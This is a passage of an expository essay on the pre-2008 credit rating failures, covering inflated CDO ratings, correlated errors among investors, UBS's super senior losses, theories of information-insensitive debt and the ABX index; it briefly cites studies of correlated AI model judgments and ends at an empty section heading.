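The agencies could have made these mistakes honestly. But they also earned more when they rated more deals, and plenty of testimony describes the pressure this created. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of Levin's Senate subcommittee, describes a drive for market share and pressure from investment banks, as well as inaccurate models and too few staff. According to Truthout's summary, *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*, the report found that analysts were threatened with dismissal if they lost lucrative business. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated CDOs of this kind, told the Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

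The emails investigators found are vivid but weaker as evidence, because the SEC examined more than two million emails and any collection that large would probably contain some embarrassing ones. In 2005 a mortgage broker wrote to the head of S&P's RMBS group about the "seeds of destruction" in the markets. In the best-known message, one analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

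Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs rated by one of the big three, which Griffin's later paper identifies as S&P. They compared the AAA share that the agency's model supported with the share the agency granted. The granted share was larger by an average of 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the deals where the model supported the least AAA, an average of 42.6% of the deal, the agency added 26.8 points. This reduced the cushion below the AAA tranche from 57.4% of the deal to 30.6%. Where the model already supported about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

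Griffin and Tang tested several possible good reasons for the adjustments, such as a skilled manager or outside insurance that the model left out, and found that they did not account for the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which is hard to reconcile with good judgment. The agency was also lenient in applying its own published default standards. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the standard for AAA, and most met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been BBB on average.

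The adjustments made the ratings worse, but they can't explain the whole collapse. A thicker cushion helps when some of a CDO's RMBS tranches fail, but not much when nearly all of them do. Although the model's output was better than the final rating, it still depended on the agency's correlation assumptions.

The issuer-pays arrangement isn't a sufficient explanation either, because companies also paid for their own ratings and those held up much better. Benmelech and Dlugosz measure downgrades in notches, or single steps on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A3. In 2002, when Moody's downgraded about 30% of corporate bonds, the average cut was 1.8 notches, compared with 5.6 for pooled securities in the first nine months of 2008. The investment banks' greater power over the agencies could explain some of the gap. But the ratings of pooled securities also depended far more on a model of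 correlation, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Commercial pressure may have done more damage by influencing which models the agencies used. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, so banks needed smaller cushions to get the ratings they wanted. In 2005 analysts at Wachovia Securities called the assumption "outdated and implausible" and weren't surprised that S&P dominated that market. An agency that took a gloomier view of house prices than its rivals would have had to demand larger cushions and would probably have lost deals. This could explain why a bad assumption survived even if nobody adopted it cynically. Many people who profited from the ratings seem to have believed them, since Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which made CDOs, also kept large amounts of them.

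Banks could also design deals around the models. Griffin and Tang note that the people who structured CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A bank could try different mixtures of assets and tranche sizes until a deal barely qualified for the rating the bank wanted. This kind of search tends to find deals whose risk the model underestimates, so even a small error could affect a large share of the deals that reached the market.

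### Why second and third ratings added little

In a sample of about 30,000 tranches held by CDOs, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 59% had two ratings, 27% had three, and only about 6% had one. If the agencies' errors had been independent, a second rating would have exposed many of the first agency's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that single ratings were less reliable. Issuers could shop for ratings by asking several agencies and using only the most generous, which should inflate the grades of tranches with one rating. After adjusting for the type and age of each security, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that these tranches were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Among AAA tranches the difference was about 14 points. Without the adjustment, tranches with one rating were downgraded less often (13%, compared with 16% for two ratings and 22% for three), possibly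 because complex securities needed more ratings and were also harder to rate. Single-rated tranches were too rare for this kind of shopping to explain the collapse.

Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Investors had accepted lower yields on the tranches with two ratings, so they paid extra for protection they did not get. This finding doesn't directly contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, whose sample consisted mostly of mortgage securities and ended before many of the downgrades. But it is strong evidence against treating a second AAA as a sign of quality in the CDO market, where the errors were largest.

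In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, Moody's and S&P gave the same initial grade to about 70% of the tranches they both rated, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.98. That alone doesn't prove that they shared errors, because two accurate agencies would also agree. But the agencies were prone to the same mistakes because they rated the same deals on information from the same banks and had little history on the newer kinds of subprime loan. According to Coval and colleagues, the standard CDO software at all three major agencies also used versions of one statistical method, the copula, to simulate defaults that tend to happen together.

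Griffin and colleagues had the assumptions of both Moody's and S&P for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by an average of 30% and their default correlations by 57%. In a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by about 10%. Yet both agencies gave AAA ratings to 96%, by value, of the dual-rated tranches that at least one of them rated AAA.

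The agencies closed much of the gap by adjusting their results. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted about 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5%. This could happen without collusion, because a banker could tell one agency about the other's preliminary view and threaten to drop whichever was stricter. An investor who saw two AAA ratings could not tell whether the agencies had reached the same view independently or one had adjusted its rating to match the other.

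Larger adjustments toward the rival agency's view predicted more downgrades at both agencies. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that an agency might have made these adjustments for good reasons, such as information that neither model used, but the adjusted ratings should then have held up well. Where S&P had initially judged a CDO's assets riskier than Moody's had, S&P later cut its rating further, and the same was true in reverse. The agencies' separate assessments had therefore contained useful warnings, which investors could not see when both ratings were AAA.

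## Why many users of one rating could not correct each other

Hundreds of institutions bought overrated securities, and many had staff who could have disagreed with the ratings. If the institutions' mistakes had been unrelated, most would have canceled out, and the market could have judged the securities better than any one institution did. But the mistakes came from the same ratings, so they didn't cancel out, no matter how many institutions made them.

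Trading a bond has an effect similar to averaging many institutions' estimates of its value, because institutions that think it is cheap bid up its price, and those that think it is expensive sell it or stay away.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose 100 institutions each estimate the value of a bond that is worth 70 cents on the dollar. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 cents, so it has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 60 and 80 cents. Part of each institution's error is common to all of them, such as the effect of a mistake in the rating, and the rest is its own. Averaging the 100 estimates mostly cancels the institutions' own errors, since some are too high and others too low, but it does not reduce the shared error.

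Let σ² be the variance of one institution's error, which is the square of the standard deviation and so equals 100 here. Let ρ be the error correlation, which in this example is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. For N institutions, the variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding institutions shrinks only the term divided by N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the other term, ρσ², a floor.

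If the institutions' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of the average is 100/100 = 1, so the average is typically off by 1 point. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5, and the average is typically off by about 7.1 points. Adding another 900 institutions would barely reduce that error.

The effective number of independent judges is the number of unrelated estimates that would give an equally accurate average. It equals

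N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which comes to about two for 100 institutions with a correlation of 0.5. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however large N is.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the average, in points | Effective number of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect by comparing two institutions, halves the effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". The formula applies to any panel of judges, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it to show that nine AI models had an effective number of about two.

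Correlated judges can also look more reliable than they are. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators with similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but their random noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel becomes more confident and stays almost as biased. The same happens to the 100 institutions if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their estimates differ from one another by only about 3 points, and an observer who thought they were independent would expect their average to be accurate to within a fraction of a point, when it is typically wrong by 9.5 points.

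Analysts who work separately can still make correlated errors. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors who see the same evidence fail the usual test of independence, because misleading evidence can mislead them all. A hundred banks that each analyzed a mortgage pool from scratch would still have used the issuer's loan file.

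### From the same mistake to the same bonds

Institutions can share a mistake about a bond without sharing ownership of it, and the reverse is also possible. A bank examiner who accepted a bond's AAA rating in 2006 was as wrong as the bank that owned it, but had no money in it. The insurers in McGuire's speech knew the bonds they were buying were overrated, and bought them to save capital.

Correlated errors tend to produce correlated holdings because institutions buy what they think is underpriced. Suppose the bond worth 70 is on sale at 80, and an institution buys it if its own estimate is above 80. To buy, it has to overestimate the bond's value by more than 10 points, which happens about 16% of the time if errors follow a bell curve. With independent errors, about 16 of the 100 institutions buy the bond, and the number is rarely below 9 or above 23. If they all make the same error, the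 expected number of buyers is still about 16, but there is an 84% chance that none buys and a 16% chance that all 100 do.

With a correlation of 0.5, the number of buyers depends heavily on the shared part of the error. About 8 institutions buy if the shared part is zero, and about 72 if it is two standard deviations too high.

Some bad bonds would have sold even if buyers' errors had been independent. As Arbuzov notes, the highest of several estimates tends to have the largest error. Among 100 independent estimates of the bond worth 70, the highest would typically be around 95, so a bank with a single bad bond to sell could probably find a buyer. But banks had trillions of dollars of AAA mortgage securities to sell, far too much for a few unusually optimistic buyers. To sell that amount at those prices, they needed most buyers to be wrong in the same direction, or not to care.

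Shared judgment can also make a market more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had an accurate signal of an asset's value, prices moved closer to that value as the models' share of trading rose. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. Prices then moved further from the true value as the models' share rose, and at full participation the gap was five to seven times the baseline. The effect depends on whether the shared source is right, and participants are badly placed to tell, because the colleagues and competitors they might check with have used it too.

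### Why a careful institution would lean on the rating

Relying on ratings often makes an institution more accurate. Suppose 100 institutions are valuing a bond. The value implied by its rating is typically wrong by 10 points, and so is each institution's own analysis, with all of these errors unrelated to each other. The best estimate an institution can make weights the rating and its own analysis equally, which cuts its typical error from 10 points to 7.1. But if all 100 do this, half of the rating's error is in every estimate, so the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 5 points, compared with 1 if they had all used only their own analysis.

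Institutions may also have reasons to give the rating more weight than its accuracy deserves. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to be right about an unknown quantity and also to stay close to what the others do. A fund that may have to sell a bond next month, for example, cares what other investors will pay for it. Everyone sees one public signal, and each person also has a private signal with an unrelated error. Each person's best choice is

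(1 − r) × (estimate of the truth) + r × (estimate of the average choice),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match the others.

Suppose the rating implies that a bond is worth 90, an institution's own analysis gives 70, and the two are equally accurate. The institution's best estimate is then 80. It knows that the other institutions have also seen the 90, and it expects their private analyses to average 80, so it expects their estimates to average 85. By the same reasoning, it expects their average guess about one another's estimates to be 87.5. Each further round of guesses about guesses moves closer to 90, because the rating is the only number that everyone knows everyone else has seen. If r is 0.5, the institution settles on 83.3, although its best estimate of the bond's value is still 80.

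In general, the public signal gets a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − r)),

where α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals (precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error). The table applies this to 100 institutions whose own analyses are as accurate as the rating.

| | Weight on the rating | Typical error of one institution | Error correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
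| No rating | 0% | 10.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rating, r = 0 | 50% | 7.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Rating, r = 0.5 | 67% | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Rating, r = 0.8 | 83% | 8.5 | 0.96 | 8.3 |

Everyone in this model is rational and knows how accurate the rating is. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) found the same effect in a broader class of models, where a motive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and raises volatility.

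Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion, that more accurate public information can do harm, is less secure. By their formula, this happens only if r is above 0.5 and private information is more than eight times as precise as public information. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favors transparency. Few banks' own analyses of mortgage securities can have been eight times as precise as the ratings, so the model gives little reason to think vaguer ratings would have helped.

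That condition concerns the accuracy of each institution's estimate. Morris and Shin also consider an official who wants only the average estimate to be accurate. If there are 100 institutions and the rating is as accurate as each one's own information, the official would want each institution to give the rating a weight of about 1%. An institution that cares only about its own accuracy should give it 50%, and it gains nothing by giving up that accuracy to improve the average.

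Morris and Shin did not estimate r for any market, so their model shows that rational overreliance is possible but not how much of it there was. They also assumed that the errors in private signals were unrelated, though they acknowledged that real private signals probably draw on some of the same information. If the banks' own analyses of mortgage securities would all have contained the same mistake about house prices, removing the ratings would have helped much less.

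### Whether investors would have made the mistake anyway

Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that borrowers, lenders and investors all expected house prices to keep rising, and that their decisions made sense given that expectation.

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published a report in which they predicted losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices. They also gave each scenario a probability.

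| House prices in the near term | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising (three scenarios) | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| Flat ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood the risk of subprime loans well. House prices later fell further than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar deals was about 22%, which fits the relationship in the table. But the analysts mistakenly gave a fall in prices a probability of only 5%. Foote and colleagues found similar optimism at JPMorgan, whose analysts were convinced well into 2007 that the decline in prices would be brief.

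Foote and colleagues also examined who lost money. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested their own money in the firm's two failing mortgage funds. The biggest winner was the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before. He made $15 billion after noticing that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-run trend. These facts count against the view that insiders knowingly sold bad bonds to outsiders. They don't help much in deciding whether the losses came from shared beliefs or from shared reliance on ratings, because a bank that trusted the ratings would have lost money too.

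If Foote and colleagues are right, investors without ratings would still have wanted to lend against American houses, and most would still have lost money when prices fell. They point out that earlier bubbles, from Dutch tulips to 1920s Florida land, happened without securitization. They compare financial crises to earthquakes, which nobody can prevent, and recommend making the housing finance system able to withstand large price swings instead of concentrating on the incentives of the people in it.

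### What securitization managers did with their own money

An analyst's published forecast might be a sales pitch. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked instead at what people who worked in securitization did with their own homes. They sampled 400 midlevel managers from the registration list for the industry's main conference in January 2006, and compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. They used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

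The managers did not sell homes in 2004 to 2006, or even avoid buying more, as they should have if they saw the crash coming. In 2005 the managers who owned homes made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 people, compared with 7 for the stock analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the stock analysts was larger in Southern California than in New York, where the bubble was smaller. The managers also did not borrow a larger share of the price than the stock analysts did, as they might have if they wanted lenders to bear the risk of a crash. Over the whole period, their housing portfolios returned about 4.5 percentage points less than the stock analysts', after adjusting for age. Managers on the selling side of the business did worse than those on the buying side.

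Nobody needed a credit rating to buy a second home, so the study is good evidence that people in the industry had reasons other than the ratings to be optimistic about house prices. Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers weren't subprime borrowers and might have hedged in ways that property records don't show. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, in a preliminary draft (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. This suggests that the optimism was not universal, and that some people whose work gave them a different view of the market did better.

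Without shared ratings, investors would have had to rely more on people like these managers, whose analyses would also have had correlated errors. Suppose each institution's own analysis typically errs by 10 points, and a shared belief about house prices accounts for half the variance in that error. The average of 100 such analyses would typically err by 7.1 points, compared with 10 if every institution copied one equally accurate rating. Replacing the rating with separate analyses would therefore reduce the error by about 30%, rather than the 90% possible if the analyses had independent errors.

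### Telling a shared source from a shared belief

A belief in rising house prices explains the mistakes about some securities much better than others. By 2012, according to Foote and colleagues, investors had lost money on less than 10% of the AAA bonds created in 2006 directly from pools of home loans without a government guarantee. They had lost money on about 90% of the AAA tranches of CDOs built from such bonds. (The figure for the loan-backed bonds includes some backed by better loans than subprime, and it counts losses, not downgrades.)

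The Lehman analysts' estimates didn't justify an AAA rating for CDOs built from BBB tranches. The analysts gave a 5% probability to a scenario with massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches of subprime deals. By their estimate, such a CDO therefore had at least a 5% chance of disaster, while Levin put the historical figure for AAA at under 0.05%. Someone who saw a 5% chance of a crash could still reasonably buy a beach house, but had no good reason to call the CDO nearly riskless. Overrating the CDOs also required misjudging how likely the BBB tranches were to fail together.

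That mistake came from a shared method as much as from a shared published rating. Foote and colleagues report that CDO analysts at both the banks and the agencies inferred the correlation from past market data that included no nationwide fall in house prices. Banning ratings would not have made the banks' errors independent if every bank had kept using this method.

Securities that depended on the same house prices but had different ratings could provide more evidence of whether buyers relied on ratings. A general belief about house prices should affect the value of both, so if buyers paid more for the better-rated one and it did no better, they were probably following the rating. Griffin and colleagues found that investors accepted lower yields on CDO tranches with two AAA ratings, and that these tranches then defaulted more often. This fits the pattern, although the deals may also have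 differed in other ways.

Another test compares investors who used ratings with those who analyzed the same bonds themselves. Paulson is a poor example because he is famous for having been right, and few people have heard of the outsiders who did their own analysis and concluded that prices would keep rising. A fair comparison would include everyone who analyzed the bonds, whatever they concluded.

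The timing of sales might also help show which investors relied on ratings. House prices began to fall in 2006, a year before the mass downgrades, so investors who relied on their own view of housing should have started selling earlier than those who relied on ratings. But many people at first thought the fall would be brief, and an investor who was slow to give up that belief would have looked much like one waiting for a downgrade.

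Even if investors would have been just as optimistic without ratings, they might not have owned the same bonds. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies sponsored by the US government, could buy only the AAA tranches of subprime deals. Foote and colleagues estimate that in many of the boom years the two companies held about half of all the subprime AAA securities issued. Without an AAA grade, the companies would have needed another justification for those purchases, however confident they were about house prices. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that securitization may have allowed more speculation than a cruder financial system could have sustained.

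## How reliance on ratings displaced independent analysis

Many of the institutions that held AAA mortgage securities employed people whose job was to question them. UBS had risk controllers, internal auditors and a research group that specialized in mortgage bonds, yet it lost far more on these securities than most of its competitors. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised the bank, investigated the losses, and its public summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), describes how nearly all of these staff came to accept the AAA rating.

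### How an AAA rating passed through UBS

UBS's investment bank made CDOs and sold them to investors. The top slice of each CDO, called super senior, ranked above even the other AAA tranches. It paid so little interest that outside buyers were hard to find, so the bank's CDO desk kept it. The desk thought this was a good trade because UBS's own AA+ rating let it borrow cheaply, and the desk earned the small difference between the interest on the CDOs and the cost of the money. That margin was only worth having on a very large amount, and by the summer of 2007 UBS held about $50 billion of super senior CDOs.

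The people who assessed each product's risk gave too much weight to the AAA rating. They treated a super senior tranche much like an AAA corporate or government bond, although a falling market can quickly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO and leave the top one exposed to losses. The bank then used this judgment to calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much its trading positions might lose in ordinary bad markets. The super senior CDOs appeared to add nothing to value at risk, so they dropped out of key risk reports. A limit on the face value of holdings would still have applied to them, but most business lines had no such limit.

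The reports also left out any position that UBS considered fully hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, so $20 million to $40 million of protection could keep a $1 billion holding out of a report. UBS eventually wrote down its super senior CDOs by about 43%, or $430 million on a $1 billion holding.

Top executives relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate losses in hypothetical crises. UBS based these on historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The rating also kept the bank's capital requirement for the CDOs low. By the time information reached senior managers, several controls seemed to show that the bank was safe, but they were all affected by the same earlier mistake, in what the commission calls a "chain reaction".

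The UBS managers in charge were still adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher risk limits. Another part of the bank had put some of its spare cash into AAA securities, expecting to be able to sell them within a month, and lost $2 billion on them. By mid-2008 UBS had written down $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on super senior CDOs.

Internal auditors at the bank told a risk committee that an AAA CDO could deteriorate suddenly. The committee ordered a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The research group published three periodicals on mortgage securities and CDOs, and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" The bank did not act on these warnings. But the research group did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so a manager who had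 read everything it published would have worried about subprime loans but had no warning about the $50 billion.

The commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took reckless risks for the sake of bonuses. It based its findings partly on UBS's own inquiry, and as the bank's supervisor it had missed the danger too, so both the commission and UBS had some reason to describe the losses as hard to foresee. The commission also blamed much besides the rating, including cheap internal funding and an ambitious growth plan. UBS's own judgment was not always better than the agencies'. The bank relied mainly on internal ratings to assess the insurers that guaranteed some of its CDOs, and it badly underestimated the chance that the insurers would fail at the same time as the CDOs.

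### What it is worth to check a safe bond

An investor who believes a bond is safe has little reason to study it. Suppose the investor is offered $100 million of an AAA tranche and thinks there is a 0.1% chance of losing $20 million. Knowing the outcome in advance would save $20,000 on average, so spending $50,000 on analysis would be a waste. If the investor thought the chance of loss was 5%, the same knowledge would be worth $1 million.

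The investor's estimate of that chance probably comes from the rating. If the true chance is 5%, the analysis is worth $1 million, but an investor who trusts the rating still thinks it is worth $20,000. An inflated rating therefore gives investors less reason to do the analysis that would expose it.

Other people's reliance on ratings can further reduce the reward for independent analysis, because studying the loans carefully does little to predict the resale price if the next buyers will go by the rating. It can also increase the reward, because the fewer people check, the more mispriced bonds are left for someone who does, as John Paulson found. But to profit from an overpriced bond they don't own, investors need a way to bet against it, and there was no index of subprime bonds to bet against until 2006.

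Firms also lose the ability to analyze bonds when they stop using it. Analysts move to other work, and files on old loans are little help in judging new ones. By 2007 UBS's risk systems did not hold enough information about the loans behind its securities, including the years the loans were made, which mattered because loans from 2005 and 2006 were much worse than earlier ones. Gorton and Ordonez, in *Collateral Crises*, model an economy in which lenders stop checking collateral. Borrowers with poor collateral can then get loans too, which produces a boom. Meanwhile, lenders' information about borrowers and one another goes out of date, until a small shock is enough to make everyone want to check at once.

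### The case for not looking

Economists disagree about whether the lack of analysis was a mistake. Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020) that debt works well for trading and short-term borrowing because nobody has a reason to examine it. If one side of a trade might have researched the bonds, the other has to worry about being stuck with bad ones. Trade is easiest when both sides know that neither has private information. In this theory, it would be best if investigating a bond were impossible.

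In their model, a bank makes a loan and later uses it as collateral to borrow from a sophisticated investor. Suppose the collateral will pay either $100 or $60, and the investor can spend $3 to find out which. In good times the chance of $60 is only 1%, so the collateral is worth $99.60 on average. Knowing the outcome would save the investor about 40 cents on average, which is less than the $3 it costs, so the investor lends $99.60 without checking.

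Then bad news raises the chance that the collateral is worth only $60 to 25%, and its average value falls to $90. If the bank tried to borrow $90, knowing the collateral's true value would save the investor $7.50 on average, so the investor would pay the $3 to find out and refuse to lend against bad collateral. To avoid this, the bank can borrow only $72, because at that amount the information is worth no more than it costs. The news reduced the collateral's value by less than $10 but cut the bank's borrowing by almost $28. Dang and colleagues think this is roughly how crises happen. Debt that nobody needed to examine becomes worth examining, and lending collapses by more than the bad news alone would justify.

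*The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), their review of the evidence, finds some support for the theory in money markets, which are often opaque on purpose. The theory helps explain why so many sensible people didn't do their own analysis. But it defends the mortgage market only if buyers and sellers were equally ignorant, and some sellers seem to have known more. *Early 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, quotes a December 2006 email in which Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman Sachs trader, recommended concentrating on "buy and hold rating-based buyers". He explained that sophisticated hedge funds would want to be on the same side of the trade as Goldman.

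The model also takes the quality of the underlying investment as given. But a mortgage lender who knows that nobody will check the loans may start making worse ones, so ignorance can do harm long before any crisis.

### Too few informed investors when trouble came

Hanson and Sunderam (2012), in *Are There Too Many Safe Securities?*, agree that safe securities save investors the cost of analysis, but argue that the market spends too little on it as a result. In their model, investors decide in advance whether to pay for tools and staff to judge pools of loans, such as databases of past loans, simulation models and trained analysts. They can't put these in place quickly once trouble starts. Lenders then fund their loan pools by selling safe debt to anyone who wants it and riskier claims to the investors who paid for the means to judge them.

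Suppose lenders want to finance $1 billion of loan pools, and informed investors have $100 million. In good times even a bad pool returns 99 cents on the dollar, so lenders can raise $990 million by selling safe debt and need only $10 million from informed investors. In bad times a bad pool might return only 50 cents. Safe debt can cover only half the cost of each pool, and informed investors have to provide the other half. Their $100 million is enough for $200 million of pools, so four-fifths of the lending stops, even though the average pool is still a good investment.

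More investors would prepare for bad times by learning to analyze risky debt if they could make money from that work in good times, but lenders sell them as few risky claims as possible because safe debt is cheaper. A lender that sold more risky claims in good times would help pay for investors' analysis, but those investors might then finance a competitor in bad times. In Hanson and Sunderam's numerical example, lenders left to themselves raise 99 cents of every dollar from safe debt in good times. A planner who wanted enough informed investors for bad times would limit them to 56 cents.

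This result holds only if informed investors cannot capture the full value of the loans they rescue. If they could, enough of them would prepare without help. Hanson and Sunderam also doubt that the universal ignorance Dang and colleagues favor could last, because when nobody else is analyzing securities, the first investor to start can make large profits.

In Hanson and Sunderam's model, nobody misjudges anything and the safe debt really is safe. The model can therefore explain why so few investors could value mortgage securities once they stopped trusting the ratings, but not why the ratings were wrong. It also implies that accurate ratings would not have preserved investors' ability to do their own analysis. Accurate ratings might have weakened that ability faster, since investors would have had even less reason to pay for it.

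The market for new securities backed by credit card debt, car loans and student loans also shut down in the crisis, though investors had not lost money on such securities. This is evidence for the model. Hanson and Sunderam quote Federal Reserve officials who explained that investors had become wary of all structured securities because they were hard to value.

### How complete the reliance was

If investors had relied only on ratings, yields on mortgage bonds would not have helped predict which bonds with the same rating would do badly. Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, tested this on 67,412 RMBS tranches issued between 2003 and 2007. He compared each tranche's yield spread at issue with its rating in late 2007 and 2008. Among tranches with the same initial rating below AAA, those with higher yields were more likely to be downgraded later.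 Buyers of these tranches evidently had information that the ratings did not reflect.

Yields on AAA tranches did not predict how the tranches later performed. These tranches made up about 90% of the rated securities by value, so yields reflected investors' independent judgment only in the remaining tenth. Adelino suggests that the two groups of tranches had different buyers. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and investment vehicles set up by banks bought mostly AAA tranches, while specialized funds and CDOs bought the lower ones. Alternatively, the same investors may have done less analysis before buying AAA tranches. Either explanation is roughly consistent with investors having little to gain from checking a bond they considered safe.

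Investors did distinguish between different kinds of AAA security. Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam calculated average spreads from the start of 2004 to mid-2007 in *The Rise and Fall of Demand for Securitizations* (2014).

| Type of bond | Average spread | Extra yield per year on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| AAA corporate bonds | 0.04% | $40,000 |
| AAA securities backed by consumer loans | 0.09% | $90,000 |
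| AAA RMBS backed by subprime and similar loans | 0.22% | $220,000 |
| AAA CDOs | 0.34% | $340,000 |
| BBB corporate bonds | 0.37% | $370,000 |

Investors were therefore earning almost as much for holding an AAA CDO as for holding the debt of a BBB company, which suggests that not everyone took the ratings at face value. But investors who ranked the risks correctly still charged far too little for them. Chernenko and colleagues think the spreads should have been roughly ten times as large. At 0.34%, UBS's $50 billion would have earned $170 million a year, so earning back the $21.7 billion would have taken about 128 years.

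Chernenko and colleagues also examined which mutual funds bought CDOs and RMBS backed by riskier loans. In 2007 these made up about 4.5% of the average fund's bonds, but experienced managers held 3.3 percentage points less than inexperienced ones. Managers who had been through the market turmoil after Russia's 1998 default also held less, and the effect seemed to come from those whose own funds had suffered. Both groups could see the same ratings, so past losses apparently served some managers as a partial substitute for independent analysis. This isn't proven, since experienced managers may have differed in other ways, but Chernenko and colleagues found little sign that they faced different financial incentives.

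Some buyers seem to have suspected the agencies of favoring big customers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that during the boom investors demanded higher yields on tranches from large issuers, including AAA tranches. This is compatible with Adelino's result if investors distrusted large issuers as a group but couldn't tell which of their AAA bonds were bad.

Investors were poor at spotting some warning signs. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that tranches from more complex RMBS deals defaulted more often. Among AAA tranches, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with a 17% increase in defaults, but investors did not demand higher yields for it. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) reported preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings more closely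 than the ratings' power to predict defaults justified.

Better analysis was possible at the time. *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) uses a simple model of mortgage risk built from information available before the deals failed. Deals that the model marked as risky later did worse than others with similar ratings, as did deals with many loans whose borrowers had provided little proof of income. An investor could have noticed both warning signs without forecasting the crash and avoided some of the worst deals, but would still have needed a view on national house prices to know how bad the rest could get.

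### The ABX index

From early 2006, investors who doubted the ratings could bet against them in a public market using the ABX, a family of indices based on the price of insurance against losses on subprime RMBS. Each series covered 20 large deals and had a separate index for each of five ratings, from AAA down to BBB− (Romey and Drut, *Analysis of Subprime RMBS Ratings in the USA*, 2008). When insurance became more expensive, the index fell.

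The ABX indices for BBB-rated bonds slipped in late 2006 and fell sharply in February 2007. *BBB- ABX Contracts are "going to zero"* (Calculated Risk, 2007) quotes a February 22 Bloomberg report that the newest BBB− index had fallen to 74.2. Insuring $10 million of these bonds cost more than $1.12 million a year, up from $389,000. Five days later, the BBB index for the same series was at 67.12, according to *ABX widening stokes credit fears*, a news report from that week. The agencies still rated all of these bonds investment grade.

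Moody's and S&P made more than 60% of their subprime RMBS downgrades from January through October 2007 on a few days in October, almost eight months after the February plunge. Moody's changed 1,325 ratings on October 11 alone.

At the February prices, a CDO made entirely of tranches like those in the BBB index would have held assets worth about 67 cents on the dollar, while its AAA investors might have been owed 80 cents. Real CDOs held some older and better securities, and an insurance price is only a rough guide to a bond's value. Still, anyone who took the index seriously had good reason to stop treating these CDOs as nearly riskless.

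### Why the warning changed so little

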